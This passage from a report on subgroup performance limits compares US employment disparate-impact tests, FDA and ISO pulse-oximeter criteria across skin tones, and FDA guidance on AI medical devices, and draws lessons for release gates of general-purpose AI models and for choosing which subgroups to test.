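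The developer of a general-purpose model may fall in between. Suppose an employer pays for access to a chatbot, writes its own instructions for ranking CVs, and rejects the bottom half unread. The model's ranking in effect determines who is rejected, but the employer designed the procedure, so Chang's test does not give a clear answer. The employer faces legal risk either way. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that buying a tool does not transfer that risk, since plaintiffs generally focus on whoever used it.

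### Questions for a release board

A release board could turn the three legal steps into questions for the team that built the model.

| Legal step | Question for the team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A practice causes a disparity | Which group does the model serve worse, at what task, and which component is responsible? | Results by group, changing one component at a time |
| The practice is justified | What does the component achieve for users that would be lost without it? | Proof that test scores predict results in real use, for each group |
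| A better alternative exists | Which alternatives did you try, and why did you reject them? | A record of each candidate's accuracy, error rates by group and cost |

The model that fails 1% of requests from 9,500 users and 21% from the other 500 makes 200 errors. Suppose the team has another version with error rates of 1.2% and 17%. It makes 114 errors in the large group and 85 in the small one, or 199 in total. The gap is about four percentage points smaller, and overall accuracy is no worse. The team would need a specific reason to prefer the first version, such as a safety problem in the second.

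The analogy is weakest at the second step. An employer justifies a test for "the position in question", but a general-purpose model has many uses. Mentioning prescription drugs less often to teenagers than to adults may be sound in advice about quitting smoking, but it would be dangerous if a teenager with diabetes asked about insulin. The board could ask for a justification for each major use, starting with those where errors do the most harm, but it can't do this for uses nobody has foreseen.

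The third step transfers better, because the team can compare two versions on the same tasks without knowing every way the model will be used. But "equally effective" is harder to judge when a model has hundreds of abilities. One version might be better in Zulu and worse at chemistry. If the team can reject an alternative for being worse at anything, it will always have an excuse, so the board should decide beforehand which abilities matter and how large a loss is acceptable.

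A release gate also has no equivalent of a plaintiff, who has been harmed and so has a reason to look for the disparity and propose an alternative. Before release, the developer holds all the data and may prefer not to look. The board could give the plaintiff's role to a separate team with access to the candidate models and time to search.

Finally, the legal test does not limit the size of a gap. An employer may keep a justified employment test if nobody can offer a better one, even if very few people from one group pass it. If a model garbles one in five requests from speakers of a dialect, the lack of a better model does not make that model safe for them. The developer can keep the old model for those users if it works better for them, or tell them that the new model does not support their dialect yet.

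## A subgroup limit in practice with pulse oximeters

US employment law sets no maximum for the gap between groups, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US medical devices, has proposed one for pulse oximeters. The FDA used to judge these devices mainly on their average error, and some devices that passed overestimated the blood oxygen of people with dark skin. The proposal, still a draft in October 2026, would keep the limit on average error and add one on how much results may differ between skin tones.

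### How skin colour affects a reading

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, that is carrying oxygen. The most accurate way to measure it is to take blood from an artery and analyse it in a laboratory machine. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a fingertip. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than haemoglobin that doesn't.

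Skin and bone absorb light too, but they do so steadily, while the amount of arterial blood in the finger rises and falls with each heartbeat. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then compares the two colours:

R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

The manufacturer has measured R in volunteers with known saturations, and the device uses those results to convert R into a percentage.

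Skin pigment can affect R. Melanin absorbs the same fraction of light during and between heartbeats, so it would cancel out of each division if each of the device's lights emitted a single wavelength. But each light emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs some parts of the band more than others, which changes the light that reaches the blood. Melanin also weakens the signal. If most of the manufacturer's volunteers had light skin, the conversion may be wrong for people with dark skin.

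The problem drew wide attention during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many patients monitored themselves at home. According to MedTech Dive, a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that Black patients were three times as likely as white patients to have low blood oxygen that the device missed. A 2022 study linked the errors to delayed eligibility for Covid-19 treatment among Black and Hispanic patients.

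### What the average error hides

Regulators summarise an oximeter's accuracy as its root-mean-square error, or Arms:

Arms = √(average of (reading − true saturation)²)

Arms combines two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, and scatter is how widely individual errors spread around that average (their standard deviation). The two add up as squares:

Arms² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose a device has a scatter of 2 points for everyone. It is right on average for people with light skin but reads 3 points too high for people with dark skin, whose Arms is √(4 + 9) = 3.6%. If two of the ten people in a test have dark skin, the overall Arms is

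√(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13) = 2.4%

The device passes a 3% limit. It would still pass, at 2.9%, if half the participants had dark skin. Recruiting a more diverse group does little good if the manufacturer averages everybody's results.

Calculating Arms separately for each group would reveal the bias in this device, but not in every biased device. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid-19 patients. All five read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. They also gave higher readings for darker skin at any given saturation, which increased the error at low saturation and partly offset it at high saturation. Arms therefore showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

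The following invented figures show how the two effects can cancel.

| True saturation | Share of readings | Bias, light skin | Bias, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Three in four | −1 point | 0 |
| 90% | One in four | +1 point | +2 points |
| Average squared bias | | 1 | 1 |

If the scatter is equal for patients with dark and light skin, the root-mean-square error (Arms) is also equal. But at 90% oxygen saturation, where a patient may need treatment, the device overestimates by twice as much for patients with dark skin. A subgroup limit on Arms would not detect this difference, because Arms gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight.

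### The old and new criteria

The FDA's 2013 guidance set a limit of 3% on Arms for most sensors. It called for at least 10 participants. Two of them, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin, but the guidance did not call for a separate result for this group. The 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allowed an Arms of up to 4%, also with 10 participants, and had no skin tone requirement.

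FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is far more demanding than the 2013 guidance it would replace. It recommends that manufacturers test at least 150 healthy adults, who breathe air with less and less oxygen as their saturation falls towards 70%. Manufacturers should collect at least 3,000 device readings, each paired with a measurement from an arterial blood sample.

Staff match each participant's forehead to the Monk scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. At least a quarter of participants must fall into each of three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). Staff also measure the skin's lightness and yellowness with an instrument and use them to calculate the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin. Martin and colleagues compared typical patients with light and dark skin, whose angles were 46° and −44°.

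The device should meet three criteria:

1. Arms is below 3% across all participants.
2. The bias of any two Monk groups differs by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.
3. The bias differs by no more than the same amounts across 100° of typology angle, measured on the skin where the sensor sits.

The FDA calls meeting the second and third criteria "non-disparate performance". In the terms used earlier, those two criteria are gap limits, while the first is an overall average.

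Each of the three results must be statistically convincing, which usually means that its whole 95% confidence interval lies within the limit. Under the old guidance, a measured Arms below the limit was enough. The health news site Medical Brief notes that many devices that passed with a measured Arms of 2.5% to 3% would fail the new criterion.

Because the manufacturer has to show that any difference is small, having too little data hurts its case, whereas in a discrimination lawsuit too little data helps the employer.

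ISO published its own revision, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April. It lowers the maximum Arms, requires a larger and more diverse group of participants, and requires manufacturers to determine "differential bias", which measures how strongly each participant's average error depends on a factor such as skin pigment. For example, if the average error rises from 0.2 points in the lightest skin to 1.4 in the darkest, the difference is 1.2 points.

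| | Participants | Arms | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, 2013 | At least 10 | Up to 3% for most sensors | Two people or 15% with dark skin, no separate result |
| ISO standard, 2017 | At least 10 | Up to 4% | No requirement |
| FDA draft, 2025 | At least 150 | Below 3%, with confidence | At least 25% in each of three groups, limits on differences in bias |
| ISO standard, 2026 | More than in 2017 | Lower than in 2017 | More diverse group, differential bias determined |

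The FDA has not finalised its draft, which was on the agency's "under construction" list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, to be done if resources permit. Even the final version will not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach that satisfies the law.

### How much voluntary guidance achieves

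Manufacturers' response to the 2013 guidance suggests that recommendations alone have limited effect. Most oximeters reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Ferryman and colleagues examined 767 public summaries of these clearances, as reported in Healio's *Diversity in pulse oximeter clearance summaries increases after 2013 FDA guidance* (2025).

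| Period | Summaries | Mention race, ethnicity or skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 25.0% |

A manufacturer whose summary omits skin tone may still have addressed it in the full application. But a hospital choosing between devices usually sees only what is public, and three-quarters of the recent summaries did not mention skin tone. The rest described it in different ways. Ferryman and colleagues call for more explicit instructions and consistent enforcement.

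Equivalence has the same weakness as a non-regression rule, since a new device can match an older one that reads too high on dark skin. To address this, the draft recommends that manufacturers compare the two devices' performance across skin tones.

The draft may already be influencing the market. In June 2026 Medtronic announced clearance for a new oximetry system that it had tested across the full range of skin tones. According to MedTech Dive, the company claims the system performs better than the FDA's draft requires. Philips received clearance for a new sensor a month later. It reported an Arms of 1.6% and said that accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. However, Philips said it had started this work before the draft appeared, and both sets of results come from the manufacturers.

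### One set of devices, four verdicts

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports a test of 34 oximeters on healthy adults under old and new criteria. The researchers tested each device on at least 24 people, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin.

| Criteria | Devices that passed, with 24 people |
|---|---|
| ISO standard, 2017 | 28 of 34 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 22 of 34 |
| Expected new ISO criteria | 21 of 34 |
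| Expected new FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

Only 11 devices read higher for dark skin than for light skin across the whole range of saturations, so the last result does not mean that 33 were biased. Small samples probably explain much of the difference, since more devices passed when the researchers included more people.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each person's average error differs from the group's average by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation), and that the three skin-tone groups are equal in size. With 24 people there are eight in each group, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

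1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 1.47 points

To show that the true difference is below 1.5 points, the manufacturer would have to measure a difference of at most 0.03, which would almost never happen even with an unbiased device. With 150 people, the margin falls to 0.59 points, so the device can pass with a measured difference of up to about 0.9, and an unbiased device would nearly always pass.

The researchers also simulated drawing different groups of participants. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. For these devices, a single small study is weak evidence of whether the device is acceptable, and manufacturers have an incentive to repeat a failed study. If a device has an even chance of passing each time, a manufacturer that runs three studies and submits the best one has an 88% chance of passing.

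The FDA's draft makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose convenient participants within a study. It recommends enrolling people consecutively from the available pool, excluding anyone whose data the manufacturer used to calibrate the device, and keeping every enrolled participant in the analysis even if some readings are missing. But a regulator would also need to know about any earlier studies that the manufacturer abandoned.

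A larger sample helps most with devices that are clearly good or clearly bad. Under the same assumptions, a device with a true difference of 1 point would pass a study of 150 people about 40% of the time. When a device is close to the limit of what the study can establish, its result will always depend partly on which people are sampled.

### How a small bias becomes a large gap

The FDA's gap limits apply to bias, but doctors and patients act on whether a reading is above or below a threshold. During the pandemic, English patients who monitored themselves at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below.

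Martin and colleagues measured what happens at these thresholds. Between 2022 and 2024, staff in 24 English intensive care units took 11,018 paired measurements from 903 critically ill patients. The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race, and deliberately included more patients with dark skin.

The five devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. This small shift accompanied a large difference in missed cases. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. The difference between skin tones ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. False alarms became less common as skin got darker.

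A shift of 1.5 points can have such an effect because of where the threshold is. Suppose that readings have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unbiased for light skin but 1.5 points too high on average for dark skin. The device raises an alert at readings of 94% or below.

| Patient | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| True saturation 92%: device misses the problem | 16% | 40% |
| True saturation 95%: device raises a false alarm | 31% | 11% |

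A patient with light skin and a true saturation of 92% gets a reading above 94% only if the random error exceeds 2 points. With dark skin, the bias already adds 1.5 points to the reading, so a random error of more than half a point is enough. At a true saturation of 80%, the device would raise an alert for practically everyone, and the same bias would not change the decision.

Many real patients are close to the threshold. In the English study, 891 blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, and 89% of these were between 88% and 92%. A test that spread its measurements evenly from 70% to 100% would give these cases much less weight than they have in practice.

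Raising the threshold for patients with dark skin would only partly help, because it would cause more false alarms. Martin and colleagues found that the oximeters' overall ability to distinguish low from adequate saturation also tended to decline with darker skin, which changing the threshold cannot fix. They did not think a single rule for doctors was possible, because the errors varied between oximeter models.

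The choice of oximeter model mattered as much as skin tone. The highest miss rate for light skin, 26.9%, was well above the lowest rate for dark skin, 7.6%. A limit on the gap between skin tones would therefore need to be combined with a ceiling on the miss rate for each skin tone. It would also need to be combined with a limit on false alarms, because a manufacturer could otherwise meet the ceiling by making every reading lower.

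The gap may be smaller among people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. The devices were also cheap fingertip models, so the results may not apply to hospital equipment. But laboratory tests on healthy volunteers may understate the bias for the patients who most need the device, because the volunteers have good circulation.

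### Whether 1.5 points is too lenient

Martin and colleagues criticise the FDA's tolerance. At the saturations they studied, the draft would allow bias to differ by up to 1.5 points across 100° of typology angle. The largest difference they found was about that size, and it was associated with many more missed cases in patients with dark skin. They suggest that regulators consider stricter criteria.

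The draft is stricter than this comparison implies because it requires statistical confidence. In the calculation for 150 people, the measured difference had to be below about 0.9 points. But a bias of 0.9 points would still raise the miss rate in the example from 16% to 29%, and a manufacturer could pass with a larger difference by testing more people.

A regulator could instead decide how much extra harm to allow and derive the bias limit from that. Suppose the miss rate for dark skin may be at most 5 percentage points higher than for light skin. In the example, it could then rise from 16% to 21%, and the bias would have to be below about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the FDA's tolerance. This bias limit depends on the device's scatter and the patient's saturation, so limiting the miss rate directly would be simpler. Philips's reported difference of less than 0.5% suggests that a much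 tighter limit on bias may be technically possible, at least in a laboratory.

### Objections to the draft

Manufacturers think the draft's requirements are too demanding. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, describes comments from Medtronic and two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA). All three wanted the FDA to align its guidance with the revised ISO standard, which was then unfinished and recommended 24 participants. AdvaMed and MDMA called the draft's 150 participants arbitrary and warned that test laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies. They said the resulting shortages could particularly affect newborns.

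MDMA also objected that the FDA had derived the figure from a device with borderline performance. That is a reasonable basis for a general minimum, since borderline devices are the ones a small study can't classify, but it is a weaker reason to require 150 people for a device that is clearly better than the limit. The draft already mentions a compromise, an adaptive study that changes its sample size as results come in. Testing of a very good device could finish early if the FDA allowed such studies to stop below 150 people.

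The warning about shortages is harder to assess, because it comes from companies that would pay for the tests. AdvaMed's point about cheap home devices is stronger. The FDA does not review oximeters sold for "general wellness" or sport, so a manufacturer facing an expensive study could relabel its product to avoid the test. Patients might then buy a less accurate device. AdvaMed wanted different requirements for home and hospital use, and clear labels on products that are not for medical purposes.

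The American Medical Association had the opposite complaint, that the draft requires too little disclosure. A device that meets the criteria can carry a prominent statement that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA plans to publish a list of such devices. The draft also recommends a general warning that skin pigment can affect readings. But the association wanted manufacturers to state explicitly when their own device had proved inaccurate for a particular group. Without that disclosure, a buyer can't tell whether a device that lacks the statement about comparable performance failed the test or was never tested.

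### Applying this to an AI release gate

Many AI systems' scores, like oximeter readings, lead to action when they cross a threshold. Suppose a classifier scores messages for signs of suicidal intent and alerts a human reviewer at 0.80 or above. At-risk messages in standard English score 0.85 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the classifier misses 16% of them. If at-risk messages in one dialect score 0.05 lower on average, it misses half of them. A ceiling on the miss rate in each dialect would rule this out, even if a limit on the difference in average scores might allow it.

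The test set needs enough borderline messages to reveal the problem. If it contains only explicit threats that score 0.99, the classifier will catch them in both dialects, just as an oximeter detects a saturation of 80% in almost anyone. The results also apply only to the threshold used in the test. If a product team later raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, the classifier would miss half of the at-risk messages in standard English and 84% of those in the dialect, so it should have to pass the release gate again after any change of threshold.

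A developer also has to decide what to do when the sample is too small. Rerunning an evaluation costs an AI team far less than recruiting 150 volunteers costs a manufacturer, so the team can more easily repeat a test until the model passes. The team should therefore fix the sample and the number of attempts in advance and record every run. If the result for a group is still inconclusive, the release notes should report it as inconclusive rather than as a pass or a failure.

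## Subgroup validation, labelling and update rules for medical AI

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters limits how much results may differ between skin tones. Its draft guidance on medical devices that use AI asks manufacturers to measure performance in each group, explain the results and define who the device is for, but doesn't limit the differences between groups.

The guidance would affect a large market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

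### What the draft asks for

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers choose their main measures and pass marks before a study begins, and justify them on clinical grounds. A typical measure is sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the device detects. As in the pulse oximeter draft, the whole 95% confidence interval usually has to meet the pass mark, not just the estimate.

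Manufacturers should report results, with confidence intervals, by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. If a hospital can choose between several operating points, the label should give subgroup results for each, because a lower threshold might catch more disease in every group but cause most of its extra false alarms in one of them.

The FDA considers AI devices especially prone to unexpected performance gaps between patient groups because models can learn patterns unrelated to the disease. If patients from one demographic group were more often ill in the training data, a model may treat belonging to that group as a sign of illness. Test data should therefore generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

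The pass marks apply to the main measures, and the draft sets no general number for them or for any subgroup. A study needs enough people for a firm conclusion about a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise "reasonable numbers" are enough. This keeps trials affordable, but a manufacturer needs less evidence about a subgroup if it makes no claim about it.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had given it second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, but Taylor reports that finalising it is a top priority for fiscal 2027. The final version would not be binding either.

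### Pass marks in a real trial and an invented one

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. It determines whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and no doctor interprets the images. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, above their preset target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%.

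The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system would have failed if the whole interval had to be above 85%. About 200 participants had the level of disease it was meant to detect. A group that made up a quarter of them would have had about 50 cases. The margin of error for sensitivity in that group would have been about 9 percentage points, so a trial large enough to judge a device overall can be too small to judge it for a minority.

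The FDA illustrates its draft with a much larger invented study, in which software looks for signs of "Disease X" in heart recordings from 25,000 patients at five hospitals. The lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value (PPV). The software passes, with a sensitivity of 84% and a PPV of 55%.

The example includes subgroup results but leaves their confidence intervals blank. The intervals in the table are estimates based on the assumption that 20% of each group has the disease, the same share as in the whole study.

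| Group | People with the disease | Sensitivity | Estimated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84–86% |
| Black | 680 | 82.9% | 80–86% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 65 | 81.6% | 71–89% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 15 | 83.6% | 59–95% |

The measured sensitivities are similar, but the data are not enough to establish that the last two groups meet the 75% limit. The example's model card, a short public summary of the software, includes a warning that performance in people under 40 may be uncertain because they made up only 10% of participants. It has no such warning for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.3%.

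The results also vary by hospital. At one hospital the PPV is 51.4%, with an estimated interval of about 49% to 54%. Because the interval extends below 50%, that hospital would miss the 50% limit if the limit applied to each site.

### Cases the device rejects

Many devices reject poor-quality images before analysing them. The FDA warns that some of the rejected images may be difficult cases rather than bad images, so rejecting them makes a device look more accurate than it is. Rejecting images can also hide a gap between groups, as in this invented test of a phone app for skin disease.

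| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Cases detected | 86 | 54 |
| Sensitivity among accepted photographs | 86 ÷ 95 = 91% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Share of all cases detected | 86% | 54% |

The app appears equally sensitive for both groups, but it finds far fewer of the cases in people with dark skin. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report how many cases the filter rejects and recalculate accuracy, counting each rejected case as an error. Evaluators could do the same for a chatbot that refuses to answer some questions, because a high refusal rate in one language could otherwise make its answers in that language look more accurate.

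### Defining who the device is for

A device's indications for use state which condition it addresses, in which patients and in what setting. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It is not for pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress quickly.

If a device works poorly in a group, the FDA may consider it unsafe for that group and authorise it for a narrower population. A manufacturer with weak evidence for people under 40, for example, could seek authorisation only for older patients. This protects younger patients from the device's errors but leaves them without its benefits. The protection is incomplete because US doctors may legally use a device outside its indications.

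The manufacturer can describe less serious weaknesses on the label. In one of the FDA's examples, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and users should know this if the device suggests that diagnosis. Such a warning is more useful to a doctor, who can order another test, than to a patient using an app at home, who may have no way to check the result.

The FDA can also impose special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. When it authorises a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, it may use these controls to require manufacturers of that type to monitor performance after release. Monitoring can reveal a change in the patient population, such as a hospital starting to serve older patients. However, most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan unless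 a special control already requires one.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Changing an authorised device can require a new application, which is a poor fit for software that improves with more data. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Congress authorised them in 2022, and the current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from August 2025.

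A plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The test method includes acceptance criteria, and an update that meets them can go out without another application. If an update misses a criterion, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update under the plan. It can keep the old version or submit a new application for the change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers changes that still need a new application.

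A plan can name a group in which the device currently performs poorly. Suppose the heart software has a sensitivity of 70% in people under 40, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it on more recordings from them. The plan might require a sensitivity of at least 80% in that group and allow it to fall by at most 2 percentage points in any other group.

| Group | Current version | Update A | Update B |
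|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| 40–79 | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Over 79 | 82% | 77% | 81% |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

Update A helps younger patients more but lowers sensitivity by 5 points in the oldest group. Update B meets both criteria. The second criterion is a non-regression rule with a small tolerance, so it allows trade-offs that a strict rule would block.

The plan also needs to specify which version each update must match. If the manufacturer always compares an update with the previous version, five updates could each lower performance in the oldest group by 2 points and still pass, for a total loss of 10 points. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

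### How much manufacturers disclose

Two reviews of public documents suggest that few manufacturers have disclosed subgroup evidence. Wu and colleagues examined 130 authorised devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021) and found that only 17 had public summaries reporting that the manufacturer had considered performance by demographic subgroup. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported study participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their ages.

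Like the pulse oximeter figures, these figures measure disclosure, not testing. They also predate the draft, which recommends that summaries describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients. With that information, a hospital could check whether the study included people like its own patients, which few of the older summaries would have allowed.

### Medical devices built on language models

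In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and sets no policy. It drew more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Few such devices exist. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025 and uses a language model for conversation on top of a fixed protocol. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance.

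The paper suggests testing a device on up to ten kinds of ability, depending on its use and risk. One is performance across subgroups, including people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy. The tests would apply to the finished product and not just the underlying model, because a company's instructions or filters could create a gap between subgroups that the model did not have.

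The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a pre-release study tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted.

For small groups the exchange is riskier. Suppose clinicians review a random sample of 500 conversations, and 1% of users speak a dialect in which the device fails one time in five. The sample would contain about five conversations in that dialect, and the chance that none of the five is a failure is

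0.8⁵ = 33%

Reviewers could easily miss errors concentrated in a small group of users, who would continue to receive bad answers. Reviewers would need to sample small groups more heavily, and the device should still have to pass a basic test for each group before release.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. RAPS reports that Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA research division, told an advisory committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make the intended use of generative AI devices hard to define. Defining it is even harder for a general-purpose model, since the same person might ask about insulin, a tenancy agreement and a poem.

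A developer could name a few major uses and the population for each, such as answering adults' medical questions in English, Spanish and Swahili. It could then set pass marks and publish results by group, as a device manufacturer would. Many uses would remain untested, but users would know which ones the evidence covers.

If a model becomes popular in a new country, its user population changes, which changes its overall error rate even if the model stays the same. Error rates for each language are more stable, so they are a better basis for a release decision than an average over last year's users.

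Narrowing the indication works poorly for a chatbot. A clinic can decide whom to screen with IDx-DR, but a Somali speaker can use a chatbot whether or not its developer has tested it in Somali, and is unlikely to see a limitation stated in the documentation. Innolitics notes that the FDA's paper makes a similar point, that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. If the model gives unreliable medical answers in Somali, the developer could have it warn users in Somali when they ask a medical question, or direct them to a health service instead of answering.

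Change control plans carry over better, because a developer that updates its model every few weeks can set the required results for each group once and apply them to every version. Without a regulator, though, the developer could relax a criterion when an update fails to meet it. Publishing the criteria beforehand would at least make such a change visible.

A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build medical products on it. The FDA's paper proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier could give the FDA subgroup test results and commit to announcing updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and suppliers may see little reason to provide one. A device manufacturer could instead negotiate a contract that lets it keep using the old version until the new one has passed its subgroup tests.

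## Choosing the groups and the number of test cases

A subgroup ceiling protects only the groups that a developer tests, and only if the test has enough cases to reveal a failure. In the FDA's invented heart study, for example, some groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. A developer must decide which groups to test and how many cases to collect from each.

### Where the list of groups comes from

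Some lists of groups come from the law, such as the sex and race categories in New York's hiring audits. A fixed list makes products comparable and stops a developer from leaving out a group with bad results. But a model may fail for reasons that legal categories don't capture, as with Whisper large-v3's trouble with Indian accents.

A developer can instead choose groups by the likely cause of error, such as language for a chatbot, skin tone for an oximeter, or camera model for software that reads photographs. A gap in error rates between these groups often suggests a remedy, such as collecting more data in one language. However, this method only covers causes that somebody has already thought of.

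Both kinds of list can miss failures that affect a combination of attributes. Suppose a model fails 20% of requests from young women and older men, and none from young men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the failure rate is 10% for each sex and each age group, so neither comparison reveals a problem. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) reports a similar effect in data from two pairs of US states. Standard measures of the overall difference were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both pairs, but the largest subgroup difference was about 0.7 in one pair and 0.3 in the other.

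Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and ten languages make 600 combinations, and many would contain almost nobody. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) notes that in a widely used dataset on US incomes, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain a single person. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in medical imaging by assessing one attribute at a time. A developer could also test the few combinations it has a specific reason to suspect, such as older speakers of a dialect if age and dialect each raise a speech recogniser's error rate.

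### Groups that nobody recorded

Some groups on which a model fails are on no list because nobody recorded the feature that defines them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example is a model that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, meaning that it usually ranked positive cases above negative ones.

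A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases, where patients are in the most danger. About 80% of the positive cases in the test set had a drain, so the model had probably learned to recognise the drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups:

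- Label more features before testing. A radiologist labelled the types of hip fracture in another test set, and the model's sensitivity was 98% overall but 90% for the 38 subtle fractures. This method finds only the groups that the person choosing the labels thought of.
- Review the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest X-rays. This can uncover surprises, but the reviewer may overlook a rare group.
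- Let an algorithm sort the test cases into clusters, using the model's internal representation of each case, and inspect the clusters with the most errors. In the chest X-rays, 17% of cases in a high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error one. In X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters did not separate the known groups well.

According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering has a basic limitation. A network learns during training to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how hospitals take images, so its internal representation may not separate the images that such a difference affects.

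Searching also turns up false alarms. If an algorithm examines a thousand possible groups, some will have high error rates by chance. Before concluding that the model fails a group, the developer should collect new cases from that group and test the model on them. If the new cases confirm the failure, the developer can add the group to the fixed list for later releases.

### Calibrating many overlapping groups

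*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which can handle thousands of groups at once for models that produce scores. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it with a quantity that must be close to zero for every group and every range of scores:

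average of (in group × in score range × (outcome − score))

The first two factors are 1 for cases that belong to the group and the range, and 0 for all others. Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 people. A group of 100 all score 70%, but only 40 of them turn out positive. The average is

(40 − 70) / 10,000 = −0.003

A limit of 0.005 for every group would accept this result even though the group's scores are 30 points too high, because the average again hides a small group's failure. Tax and colleagues address this by scaling the limit to be stricter for smaller groups.

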